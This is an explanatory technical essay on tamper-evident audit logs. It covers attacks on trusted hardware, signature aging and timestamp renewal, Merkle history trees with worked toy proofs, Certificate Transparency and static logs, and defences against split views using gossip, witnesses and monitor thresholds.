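In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack on secure hardware. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the computer to place a device between its processor and memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device uses off-the-shelf parts and costs under $1,000. By observing the encrypted memory traffic, the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including attestation keys from fully updated machines with trusted status.

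Anyone who holds an attestation key can sign a statement that the approved logging program is running in protected memory, even if a different program is running outside it. Researchers demonstrated this kind of deception on Nvidia's graphics processors by running workloads outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's attestation check.

Intel and AMD both published advisories. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for its technology. That position is reasonable for a customer worried about remote intruders, but much less reassuring for an auditor worried about a dishonest operator, who owns the server and can open the case.

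If the auditor checks only that some genuine processor signed the attestation, the attacker doesn't need the vendor's server and can use a key extracted from any processor of an accepted type. Accepting only particular machines would make the attack harder, but the auditor would then need another way to learn which machines those are and who has access to them.

Some attacks on these processors don't need physical access. CacheWarp, a 2023 attack listed in a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, broke the integrity protection of AMD's system using only software. In February 2025, Google found that AMD processors used a weak hash to check their own internal code, which let an attacker load a malicious version. Secure hardware still helps against an intruder who controls the operating system, but a record that has to stand up against the machine's owner also needs other evidence.

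### Why signatures age

Timestamps and attestations are both signatures, which become easier to forge as computers and mathematics improve. In RSA, one of the oldest and most widely used signature systems, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can factor the product into those primes can compute the private key and use it to sign a document with any date on it.

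This has already happened to a defunct certificate authority. In March 1999 the Netscape browser shipped with 512-bit RSA keys belonging to E-Certify, a Canadian company. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes factoring them on a desktop computer to reconstruct the private keys. Netscape removed the keys in 2002, so this doesn't put anyone's browsing at risk. But if an archive held contracts from 1999 that depended on those keys, nobody could tell from the signatures alone whether a contract was an original or a forgery made this year.

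Longer keys take more work to factor. From 2020 until September 2026, the public record was an 829-bit number, which took about 2,700 core-years (one core-year is one processor core running for a year). The record was then broken twice in 16 days. The second number was RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number that Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring with Anthropic's AI model Claude on 19 September. Weis, who works at Anthropic, used otherwise idle graphics processors, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

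The usual estimate for the work needed to factor a large number N with the number field sieve, the method behind these records, is

exp(1.923 × (ln N)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln N)<sup>2/3</sup>).

This estimate is rough because it ignores smaller terms. It implies that breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as breaking RSA-896, and a 2,048-bit key about 35 billion times as much. So an organisation with a lot of hardware could now break 1,024-bit keys, while Ivezic thinks non-quantum computers still can't break 2,048-bit keys. Public websites stopped using 1,024-bit keys more than a decade ago, but that doesn't protect anyone who still relies on documents signed with them.

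A forger may not need to factor the key. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, discusses an attack that forged 1,024-bit RSA signatures without recovering the private key. It took 1,380 core-years over about five months, roughly half the computation required for the 829-bit factoring record. The method dates from 2007 and works only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting that RSA signatures normally include. In November, Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had reduced the computation needed both to forge 1,024-bit signatures and to factor the keys. Neither result breaks 2,048-bit keys.

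### The warnings of December 2026

Many newer systems sign with elliptic curves, which rely on a different mathematical problem and allow much shorter keys. These signatures may now be at risk too. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

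They didn't say which systems are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", partly because the NSA still allows RSA and a larger curve in some roles. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA had already specified those alternatives in earlier guidance and would probably have repeated them without any new attack. Hurst is right that the wording can't show whether the curves are broken or weakened. But Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed on the discovery, advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It would be unwise to plan a long-lived archive on the opposite assumption.

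Replacing a weak key makes a website safe from then on, but an archive remains at risk because the new key doesn't protect signatures made with the old one.

### Renewing old timestamps

The remedy is to get a new timestamp, made with a stronger method, before the old one becomes forgeable. For the manager's approval, it might go like this:

1. In March 2026 the manager signs the approval, and a timestamp authority signs its hash and the time. Both use elliptic curves.
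2. In January 2027 a second authority, which uses a post-quantum signature, timestamps the approval, the manager's signature and the first timestamp together.
3. In 2031 a forger computes both of the elliptic-curve keys and produces a different approval, with a perfect signature and a perfect timestamp from March 2026.
4. In 2032 an auditor sees that the genuine approval has a post-quantum timestamp from January 2027 and the forgery doesn't. The auditor rejects the forgery.

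The firm can renew many records at once by hashing them into a Merkle tree and timestamping the root. But if the hash function is the weak part, the firm has to rehash the documents with a new one, because a new signature on the old hash would also be valid for any substitute document with the same hash.

All of this fails if a forger could already compute the old keys when the firm renewed. The auditor therefore needs to know roughly when the old method became unsafe, but Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. Someone else may also have found the same weaknesses earlier and kept them secret. In the example, January 2027 could turn out to have been too late to renew, so there is a good case for renewing important records now.

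The firm can also protect its records without a signing key, by printing the top hash of its tree in a newspaper or depositing it with several unrelated organisations. Years later, an auditor can recompute the hashes and compare the result with an old copy of the paper. A forger who had factored a key would still have to find different records that give the same hash, or replace the newspaper in every library. Like a timestamp, this kind of anchoring proves that the data existed by a certain date, but less precisely, because each published hash covers everything since the previous issue. The proof can still be checked if the authority or the database that held the record closes.

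Post-quantum signatures may also become less secure over time. In November 2026 the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) assessed a new quantum attack, found by Anthropic, on mathematical problems related to those behind ML-DSA, one of the main post-quantum signature standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking the standard and would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. But the group expects the attack to improve and encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics. An archive that follows this advice would have two timestamps on each record, one from each scheme. If one scheme broke, the archive could use the other to protect the record while it arranged a replacement.

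## Append-only logs whose operator must prove good behaviour

A firm that hands its log to an outside vendor could check the vendor by downloading the whole log and recomputing the hash chain. This is practical for a few thousand payments, but Crosby and Wallach point out that auditors can't skip entries in a chain, so each must eventually receive all of them. With millions of entries, most auditors would probably stop checking and go back to trusting the vendor.

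Crosby and Wallach's history tree lets an auditor check a log with little computation. The auditor can ask whether a certain payment is in the log, or whether today's log still begins with the same entries as the log in March. The operator has to answer with a short proof, which the auditor checks by calculation, so a dishonest operator can't give a false answer that passes.

### A tree of seven payments

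The history tree is a Merkle tree that can grow. The operator hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one value, the root, remains.

This toy version is simple enough to work by hand. The hash of an entry is its amount times 3. The hash of a pair is the left value times 7, plus the right value. Both hashes keep only the last three digits.

| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
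|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount (€) | 120 | 4,800 | 75 | 210 | 260 | 90 | 900 |
| Hash | 360 | 400 | 225 | 630 | 780 | 270 | 700 |

| Entries covered | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 7 × 360 + 400 = 2,920 | 920 |
| 3–4 | 7 × 225 + 630 = 2,205 | 205 |
| 5–6 | 7 × 780 + 270 = 5,730 | 730 |
| 1–4 | 7 × 920 + 205 = 6,645 | 645 |
| 5–7 | 7 × 730 + 700 = 5,810 | 810 |
| 1–7 (the root) | 7 × 645 + 810 = 5,325 | 325 |

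Entry 7 has no partner yet, so its hash moves up a level and joins the hash of entries 5–6. Crosby and Wallach's original version instead pairs it with a marker for an empty slot. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries to produce a checkpoint.

Suppose the auditor has the checkpoint and a copy of entry 2, the €4,800 payment to the printer. To prove that the entry is in the log, the operator sends an inclusion proof of three values: 360 for entry 1, 205 for entries 3–4 and 810 for entries 5–7. The auditor hashes the entry, which gives 400, and works upwards:

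- 7 × 360 + 400 gives 920
- 7 × 920 + 205 gives 645
- 7 × 645 + 810 gives 325

The result matches the signed root, so the payment is the second entry in the log. The auditor didn't need to see any of the other payments.

### Proving that the log has only grown

In March, when the log had three entries, the auditor saved its root, 7 × 920 + 225 = 6,665, shortened to 665. The operator now has to use a consistency proof to show that the first three of the seven entries are unchanged. It sends four values: 225 for entry 3, 630 for entry 4, 920 for entries 1–2 and 810 for entries 5–7. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the same four nodes in its example of a shortest possible proof.

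The auditor uses them to compute both roots. The old root is the last three digits of 7 × 920 + 225, which are 665. For the new root, 225 and 630 give 205, then 920 and 205 give 645, then 645 and 810 give 325. Both roots match. The values 920 and 225, which cover the first three entries, went into both calculations, so the two logs must share those entries.

Suppose the operator changes entry 2 from €4,800 to €480 and rebuilds the tree. The hash for entries 1–2 becomes 960 and the new root becomes 285, which the operator signs. An inclusion proof for the false €480 entry would pass, because the altered tree is internally consistent. But the operator can't produce a valid consistency proof, because the same value for entries 1–2 has to work in calculating both the old root and the new one.

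| Value the operator sends for entries 1–2 | Old root (should be 665) | New root (should be 285) |
|---|---|---|
| 960, from the altered log | 945, fails | 285, passes |
| 920, from the original log | 665, passes | 325, fails |

### Why the proofs hold

Crosby and Wallach formally define tamper evidence as a requirement that consistent checkpoints agree on the entries they share. Let C<sub>j</sub> be the checkpoint for a log's first j entries and C<sub>k</sub> a later checkpoint. Suppose an auditor has a valid consistency proof between the two, and valid inclusion proofs that entry i is X under C<sub>j</sub> and Y under C<sub>k</sub>. If i ≤ j, X and Y must be the same entry.

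The toy hash function doesn't satisfy this definition. The operator could send the original 920 for entries 1–2 but replace the 810 for entries 5–7 with 770. The old root is still 665, and the new one is still 285, the last three digits of 7 × 645 + 770 = 5,285, so both checks pass. This works because two different pairs, 925 with 810 and 645 with 770, have the same hash. With a real hash function, nobody can find such a collision.

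Suppose an operator had valid proofs for two different entries in the same position. Calculations that end in the same root must have combined the same two values in the last step, or else the operator has found a collision. The same reasoning applies at each level below. At the bottom, the two different entries would need to have the same hash, which is also a collision. The consistency proof extends this argument across the old and new trees, because the values for the shared entries go into both roots.

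This argument requires the operator to hash entries differently from pairs of hashes. Otherwise the operator could pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The toy version multiplies by different numbers for each, while real logs put a different byte in front of the data.

Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, point out a gap in Crosby's own proof. It assumes that every root comes from a real list of entries, but a dishonest operator can sign any number it likes. They prove, without this assumption, that an operator can't present two different lists under one root, prove the inclusion of an entry that isn't in the list it presents, or prove that two lists are consistent unless the later one begins with the earlier one. For each result, they give a procedure that turns any successful cheat into a hash collision.

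The history tree stops a dishonest operator, an editor or an intruder from rewriting entries under a checkpoint that an auditor has saved, though an intruder can still submit false entries after the break-in. The guarantee covers only checkpoints that somebody has connected with a consistency proof, so it doesn't by itself stop the operator from showing different logs to the bank and the auditor.

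### Proof sizes and speeds

An inclusion proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log adds only one level. A log of 80 million entries has 27 levels. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, which also stored some searchable details with each hash, a proof for a random event in a log of that size was about 3 KB. A proof from a hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB.

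The prototype ran on one core of a 2007 desktop computer, logging four million events from a department's servers, replayed 20 times. It logged 1,750 events a second and spent 83% of its time on signatures. With the signing done elsewhere, it would have reached 10,500 a second. The servers produced only about ten events a second, so even the slower rate was ample.

The prototype produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events, which were still in memory, but only 32 a second for events chosen at random from the whole log, because it had to fetch them from disk. An auditor who checks old entries at random would get proofs at the slower rate.

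Current software for public logs handles similar loads. Transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT* reports up to 1,700 requests a second on test logs in the cloud and 10,000 on a local machine.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest deployment of these trees records website certificates. Browsers accept certificates from hundreds of authorities, and originally nobody kept a public log of the certificates they issued. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* (Zeltser, 2026) explains that the design relied on the assumption that authorities would not issue fraudulent certificates.

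In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued a valid certificate for google.com. Anyone with this certificate and its private key could impersonate Google to a browser. According to Dowling and colleagues, attackers may have used it for weeks before 28 August, when the discovery of large-scale interception of users in Iran exposed it. Google had no list of issued certificates in which it could have found this one earlier.

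Google proposed Certificate Transparency in response to this kind of fraud. A draft standard from September 2012, *Certificate Transparency*, already had inclusion and consistency proofs. The system usually works like this:

1. An authority sends a log the details of a certificate that it is about to issue.
2. The log's operator returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, conventionally 24 hours. The technical name for this promise is a signed certificate timestamp.
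3. The authority puts the promise in the certificate and gives the certificate to the website.
4. A visitor's browser checks the authority's signature on the certificate and the log operator's signature on the promise.
5. The operator adds the certificate to the tree and signs a new checkpoint.
6. The website's owner, or a service acting for the owner, reads the new entries and looks for certificates that the owner didn't request.

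In September 2015, Google's staff found unrequested certificates for two of its subdomains within three days of the certificate authority Thawte issuing them. Certificate Transparency doesn't stop a rogue signer like the one at DigiNotar from obtaining a false certificate. But if browsers require a log's promise to include each certificate, the signer has to publish the false certificate where the domain's real owner can find it.

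The promise spares authorities from waiting for the operator to update the tree, but it also gives an attacker time. The operator may add a certificate at the very end of the permitted delay, then keep serving a checkpoint that is as old as the delay. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that someone can use a false certificate for at most twice the delay before it becomes visible, or 48 hours with the conventional limit.

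### When the operator breaks its promise

In an omission attack, the operator signs the promise but never adds the certificate to the log. The browser accepts the certificate because the promise has a valid signature. The owner, who watches the log, doesn't see the certificate because it isn't there.

Dowling and colleagues note that cryptography can supply evidence that an operator broke its promise to add a certificate by a deadline, although it can't force the operator to keep that promise. The evidence consists of the promise, a checkpoint signed after the deadline, and the complete list of entries under that checkpoint. The list has to be complete because the tree stores certificates by position, so there is no short proof that one is absent. Dowling and colleagues also proved that nobody can use such evidence to frame an honest operator if nobody can forge its signature or find hash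 collisions.

Somebody still has to notice the omission, and in an attack like the one in Iran, only the victims' browsers would have the promise. A browser could ask the operator for an inclusion proof, but this would tell the operator which website the user is visiting. Under another proposal, the browser would keep the promises it receives and give them to the website on later visits. If the attacker is no longer intercepting the connection by then, the real website will receive a promise for a certificate it never requested.

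A simpler defence is for browsers to require promises from several logs. An authority colluding with one operator would then have to recruit others. If all of them collude, the browser accepts the false certificate even though it appears in no log.

Honest operators also break promises. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) mentions multiple incidents in which important logs missed the deadline, so a missing certificate might be the result of either an attack or an overloaded database. Slides from Transparency.dev describe Chrome's monitor, which checks whether logs are available, include the certificates they should, and remain consistent. Chrome can retire a log after a serious failure. This is a strong penalty, but it also disrupts everyone who relies on the log, which gives browsers a reason to be reluctant.

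### Static logs

Defending against collusion requires enough independent operators, and the original logs were expensive to run. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that also operates logs, was paying almost a million dollars a year for its own. Aas reports that Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. It kept each log in a database of 7 to 10 terabytes, and a test log failed when it reached the database software's 16-terabyte limit. Readers who tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded the database. Limiting their download speed protected it but also delayed people looking for false certificates.

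In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda proposed a cheaper design, the static log. The operator publishes the tree as ordinary files called tiles, each containing 256 hashes or certificates. Readers download the tiles they need and build the proofs themselves, so the operator doesn't have to compute a proof for each request. A full tile never changes, so it is easy to copy and cheap to store. Combining a tile's 256 hashes in pairs covers eight levels of the tree. A log of 80 million entries has about 27 levels, so a reader needs only about four tiles of hashes for an inclusion proof.

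Static logs also change the promise, which now states the position the operator has assigned to the certificate in the log. Let's Encrypt's logs finish adding the certificate before they return the promise, which removes the delay. But DeBlasio (2025) acknowledges in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that an operator could assign the position and publish the entry later. Chrome therefore allows static logs a delay of at most one minute.

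A dishonest operator could still sign a promise and leave the certificate out, but this would be much easier to prove. If the promise gives position 5,000 and the log has a different certificate there, an inclusion proof for that other certificate is enough to expose the operator, so nobody has to download the whole log.

MerkleMap, a search service that doesn't support static logs, objects in *Static Certificate Transparency* that readers can no longer request a proof using only a certificate's hash, and that Chrome's market position, not a standards body, is driving adoption. Stating the certificate's log position in the promise mostly answers the first objection. The second is harder to answer, because a log that Chrome doesn't accept is of little use to a certificate authority.

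Static logs have still been adopted quickly. Chrome began accepting them in March 2025, provided each certificate also had a promise from an older kind of log. By November, three operators had static logs that Chrome accepted, and DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping that condition and letting certificate authorities rely on the change from mid-March 2026 at the earliest. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only static logs as operating.

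ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search* counts 84 active logs and 115 archived or read-only ones, with 127.4 billion entries between them. If one log held all of these entries, an inclusion proof would still need at most 37 hashes, or slightly more than 1 KB.

The next change is to make logging part of issuing a certificate. Post-quantum signatures are large, and Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that simply replacing current signatures with them would break about 5% of connections on real networks. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each authority keep a log of everything it issues, with other parties countersigning its checkpoints. The certificate then contains proof that it was logged instead of a promise to log it. This rules out the omission attack, because an authority can't produce the proof without first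 putting the certificate in a tree.

Let's Encrypt chose this design in June 2026. Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) announced a new authority that will issue such certificates. Google plans to have them in production by about the end of 2027, according to *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026).

Existing logs can't simply switch to new signatures. Laurie and colleagues say that if a log's signature or hash method becomes weak, the operator should freeze the log, publish a final checkpoint and start a new log. A forger who later computes the old signing key could sign a false checkpoint, but couldn't produce a consistency proof linking it to the genuine final one as long as the hash function remains secure.

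### What to put in an entry

The people affected by a log entry need enough detail to find it and judge whether it is right. Laurie and colleagues require a log to store each certificate with the whole chain of certificates used to verify it, so that an authority can't avoid blame by logging only part of the chain. If a log held only hashes, Google could confirm that a certificate it already had was in the log, but couldn't discover one it had never seen.

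The drawback is that everyone else can read the details too. A certificate names the websites it covers, and an attacker can learn what a server does from a name like payroll.example.com. ctlogs.dev lets anyone search 6.8 billion host names, including some that no longer exist.

In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda works through this problem for a service where people look up the encryption key for an email address. Logging each address with its key lets users check that the operator hasn't added a false key for them, but it also publishes everyone's address. Hashing the addresses doesn't help much, because an attacker can hash likely addresses and look for matches. The same attack would work on the firm's payments, since amounts and account numbers are easy to guess.

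Valsorda uses a verifiable random function, which is similar to a hash function but has a private and a public key. Only the operator, who has the private key, can compute the value for an address. The operator can also produce a proof that the value is correct, which anyone can check with the public key. Looking up a key then takes four steps:

1. The user's program sends an email address to the operator.
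2. The operator returns the encryption key, the proof for the address's value, an inclusion proof and a checkpoint.
3. The program checks the proof for the value, which confirms that the entry belongs to this address.
4. The program checks that an entry with this value and this encryption key is in the log.

The owner of an address can get its value from the operator and search the log for every key listed under that value. Each address has only one correct value, so the operator can't hide a false key under a second value. An attacker can still test guesses by asking the operator about one address at a time, but the operator can limit the number of queries.

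Somebody could also add harmful content to a log that nobody can edit. Certificate logs reduce this risk by accepting only certificates that lead back to an approved authority. The risk is smaller for Valsorda's service because encryption keys are short, but a user could still spell out an offensive message in something that looks like a key. The service therefore logs only the hash of each key and keeps the key in an ordinary database, where the operator can delete it.

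Because of this separation, a key's hash remains in the log even if the database loses the key. The owner then can't tell whether the operator lost the key by accident or is hiding a false one. Valsorda's service therefore saves each key before logging its hash.

### Deleting entries without breaking the proofs

A tree allows some deletion. In the payment log, the operator could delete the text of entry 4 and keep its hash, 630. Every root would stay the same, and every proof about the other entries would still work. If the deleted text is easy to guess, someone could still work it out from the hash, so the firm should add a random value to each entry before hashing it and delete that value along with the text.

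When a user asks to leave, the operator of Valsorda's service can similarly stop giving out the value for that user's email address. Nobody new can then find out which entries belong to the user or whether the user ever had an account, but anyone who saved the value earlier can still find the old entries.

Neither method shows that the operator was allowed to delete what it deleted. Crosby and Wallach's safe deletion does. Each hash in the tree also covers a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest payment. Suppose the firm allows the vendor to delete payments under €300:

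| Entries | Largest payment | Can the vendor delete them all? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | €4,800 | No |
| 3–4 | €210 | Yes |
| 5–6 | €260 | Yes |

If an auditor later asks for entry 4, the vendor sends the hash and the maximum for entries 3–4, with the other values needed to compute the root. The maximum is below €300, so the vendor didn't have to keep either entry. Changing a maximum afterwards would change the root, but auditors can't tell from the root whether the maximum was correct to begin with. They therefore need to check each maximum against the entries while those entries still exist.

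Safe deletion also removes some of the hashes that consistency proofs need. The proof from three entries to seven used the separate hashes of entries 3 and 4, but the vendor now has only their combined hash. Auditors therefore have to finish checking checkpoints that depend on such hashes before the vendor deletes them. In a test on four million events, Crosby and Wallach kept only the events from one server, which removed 98.1% of the events and 95.1% of the tree's nodes.

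Certificate logs use a cruder method. Operators divide them by the certificates' expiry dates and delete a whole log some time after everything in it has expired. In 2021 Let's Encrypt announced that it would freeze its logs for 2019 and 2020 in March and delete them in April (*Retiring Let's Encrypt Testflume and Oak 2019/2020 CT shards*). Deleting the logs saved disk space but did little for privacy, because Google kept public copies of the main logs. Search services keep copies too, and ctlogs.dev still has certificates from 2013.

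## Stopping a log from showing different histories to different readers

An attack in which an operator shows different logs to different readers is called a split view.

Suppose the bank now releases a payment only if the manager's signed approval is in the vendor's log, and the manager reads the log every week to look for approvals they never gave. A thief with a copy of the manager's key signs an approval for €900. If the approval goes into the log, the manager will find it, and if it doesn't, the bank won't pay. So the thief bribes the vendor to show the bank a log with the approval and the manager a log without it.

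### Two logs that both pass

Both logs start with the same three approvals, for €120, €4,800 and €75. The toy hash functions from the previous section give these a root of 665, which the bank and the manager have both saved. The vendor then adds a different fourth entry to each log.

| | The bank's log | The manager's log |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 4 | €900, forged | €210, genuine |
| Hash of entry 4 | 700 | 630 |
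| Hash of entries 3–4 | 7 × 225 + 700 = 2,275, so 275 | 7 × 225 + 630 = 2,205, so 205 |
| Root | 7 × 920 + 275 = 6,715, so 715 | 7 × 920 + 205 = 6,645, so 645 |

The bank asks for an inclusion proof for the €900 approval. The vendor sends 225 and 920, from which the bank computes 275 and then 715, the root the vendor signed. The bank also asks for a consistency proof from the old checkpoint, and the vendor sends 225, 700 and 920. 920 and 225 give the old root, 665, and all three give 715. The manager runs the same check with 630 in place of 700 and gets 665 and 645, so every proof passes.

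From now on the vendor has to keep the two logs separate, even after the theft, because readers would notice a merge. If it adds the same fifth approval, for €260, to both logs, the roots still differ, at 785 and 295. With a real hash function, no valid proof can link a checkpoint from one log to a later checkpoint from the other. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), a draft IETF standard for messaging services, points out that a reader who has accepted one side of a fork will therefore reject the other side forever.

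### Why the bank can't find out alone

An honest vendor whose only log contained the approvals for €120, €4,800, €75 and €900 would send the bank the same entries, roots and proofs as the dishonest vendor does. Any calculation the bank makes from them would give the same result in both cases, so the bank can't use them to tell which vendor it has, even if the proofs were longer. It needs information from someone who might be looking at the other log.

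Once the bank and the manager compare checkpoints, the two signed roots prove that the vendor showed them different histories. If the manager's latest checkpoint covers five entries, the manager can still compute the root of the first four and show that it isn't 715.

### Gossip among readers

The simplest remedy is for readers to compare checkpoints, which log designers call gossip. A checkpoint is short, and McMillion notes that two people could compare theirs by scanning a QR code. But if the bank compares checkpoints only with other banks, and the vendor shows all of them the same log, their checkpoints will match even if the vendor shows other readers a different log. McMillion therefore requires gossip to connect all readers, directly or through others. A dishonest reader in the middle can't forge a checkpoint but can fail to pass one on, so readers who were shown different logs must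 be connected by at least one path of honest readers.

A reader can also check alone by contacting the vendor through an anonymous channel. If the vendor shows anonymous callers the manager's log, the bank will see a root that doesn't match its own on its first anonymous request. If the vendor picks one of the two logs at random each time, it has about a one in a thousand chance of going undetected after ten requests. This works only if the vendor can't recognise the bank from its network address or the timing of its requests.

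*CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers proposed gossip protocols for Certificate Transparency, but nobody standardised or deployed them. The web's certificate logs therefore still have no general mechanism for detecting split views. Chrome partly fills this gap by checking a small share of the logs' promises to include certificates with Google, using queries that hide which certificate the user received.

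Google's log of Go software packages has a working gossip service. Go's tools save the latest checkpoint on each programmer's computer, but programmers must upload it themselves to have it checked. According to Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*, the service then reports whether the checkpoint agrees with the copy of the log that Source Spotter audits, which had 50.1 million verified entries in February 2026.

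Gossip also works too late for the bank. It would release the €900 first and learn about the fork at the next comparison.

### Witnesses

A witness, an independent party that countersigns checkpoints, lets the bank check before it pays. The process has four steps:

1. The vendor sends the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof from the last checkpoint the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof, countersigns the new checkpoint, and stores it in place of the old one.
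3. The vendor gives readers the checkpoint with the countersignature attached.
4. The bank and the manager reject any checkpoint that lacks the countersignature.

A witness that has signed the root 645 for four entries will refuse to sign 715 for four entries, and no proof can show it that the log with root 785 extends the log with root 645. If the witness is honest and everybody requires its signature, the vendor can't maintain a fork.

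Running a witness takes few resources because, as Valsorda points out, it stores only one checkpoint per log and checks only short proofs. Waiting for countersignatures adds less than a second to each new checkpoint. Witnesses don't read the entries, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, so a witness would sign a log full of forged approvals as long as no earlier entry had been changed or removed. Witnessing still works when the operator is dishonest, but it doesn't stop a rogue signer or an intruder from submitting false entries. It does ensure that those entries appear in the log that the manager reads.

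The vendor could still show the manager an old checkpoint from before the forged approval, with genuine countersignatures. Valsorda's first monitoring tool for the email keyserver missed this attack. He fixed it with about 15 lines of code that check the witnesses' timestamps on the countersignatures. The keyserver publishes a checkpoint at least once a day even when nothing has changed, so a reader can treat a much older one as suspicious.

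### How many witnesses are enough

With only one witness, the protection depends on that witness being honest, and payments stop whenever it goes offline. Most designs therefore use several witnesses and require signatures from some of them. But if the bank accepts any three signatures out of ten, the vendor can show one log to three witnesses and the other log to three different ones, and get enough signatures for both even if every witness is honest.

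Suppose there are n witnesses, of which f are corrupt and will sign anything. The bank requires k countersignatures, and the manager, who monitors the log, requires m. To maintain a fork, the vendor needs k witnesses to sign the bank's log and m to sign the manager's. Since there are only n witnesses, at least k + m − n of them must sign both. An honest witness never does that, so the fork is impossible if this overlap is larger than the number of corrupt witnesses:

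k + m − n > f, or equivalently k + m > n + f.

If there are ten honest witnesses and the bank requires three signatures, the manager must require at least eight, because the two requirements must add up to more than ten. With only seven, the vendor could get witnesses 1 to 3 to sign the bank's log and witnesses 4 to 10 to sign a different log for the manager. If witness 3 is corrupt, it can sign both logs, which gives the manager's log eight signatures, so the manager must require nine.

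Corrupt witnesses can also refuse to sign, so the manager can count on only n − f signatures. The table applies this limit to ten witnesses.

| Corrupt witnesses (f) | Signatures the bank requires (k) | Signatures the manager needs (m) | Signatures the manager can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

With two corrupt witnesses and k = 3, the manager needs all ten signatures but may get only eight. Raising k to five solves the problem. In general, k must be at least 2f + 1 to protect the manager from forks and ensure it can get enough signatures.

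Valsorda gives the example of requiring signatures from three out of ten witnesses, and says that monitors must then periodically receive signatures from at least eight. A low threshold keeps the service running when several witnesses are offline, because the bank can't wait for them but the manager can. However, a fork can last until the manager next asks for eight signatures.

### The keyserver's policy

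Valsorda's keyserver is a real service that uses witnesses. Its default policy names three and requires two signatures. One witness belongs to TrustFabric, a Google team that builds transparency logs, another to the VPN company Mullvad, and the third to Geomys, Valsorda's own organisation. Adding witnesses took 43 new lines of code.

Users and monitors each require signatures from two of the three witnesses, so k + m is 4 and n is 3. The rule holds if f is zero. But Geomys runs both the log and one of the witnesses, so if it is dishonest, f is 1, and 4 is not more than 3 + 1. Geomys could get TrustFabric to sign one version of the log and Mullvad to sign another, then add its own signature to both, and each version would satisfy the policy.

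So the default policy doesn't protect against the attacker that witnesses are mainly meant to stop. It still helps against someone who steals the log's key but not the Geomys witness's key. This is easy to fix. A monitor could require all three signatures, or everyone could require both TrustFabric's and Mullvad's, but an outage at either organisation would then delay new checkpoints.

Two of the witnesses are also not meant for serious use. Transparency.dev lists TrustFabric's as a development witness that "should not be relied upon for any reason", and Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the Geomys witness is fairly likely to run into bugs. This is understandable because Valsorda presents the keyserver as a demonstration, and users can replace the default policy with a stricter one. People who copy the design should probably use a different list of witnesses.

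### Monitors that sign together

Kong and colleagues propose giving the job to the monitors that already read certificate logs. Their design, CTng, assumes an attacker who controls any number of certificate authorities, logs, websites and browsers, but at most f monitors. It needs at least 2f + 1 monitors and works in fixed periods:

1. At the end of each period, every log sends all the monitors its signed root and the period's new certificates.
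2. Each monitor forwards the first root it receives from a log to the other monitors. It then waits long enough for any conflicting root to arrive.
3. If the certificates match the root and no conflict has appeared, the monitor signs the root with its share of a joint key. Any f + 1 shares combine into one signature.
4. Browsers download the jointly signed roots once per period. Each certificate carries its own inclusion proof, which the browser checks against the root.

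If two conflicting roots are found, the monitors jointly sign a notice against the log, and browsers download this notice too. A joint signature requires f + 1 shares. Since at most f monitors are corrupt, at least one share must come from an honest monitor, and the f + 1 or more honest monitors can sign without the others. A browser can download the result from any source because it can check the joint signature to confirm that the result is genuine.

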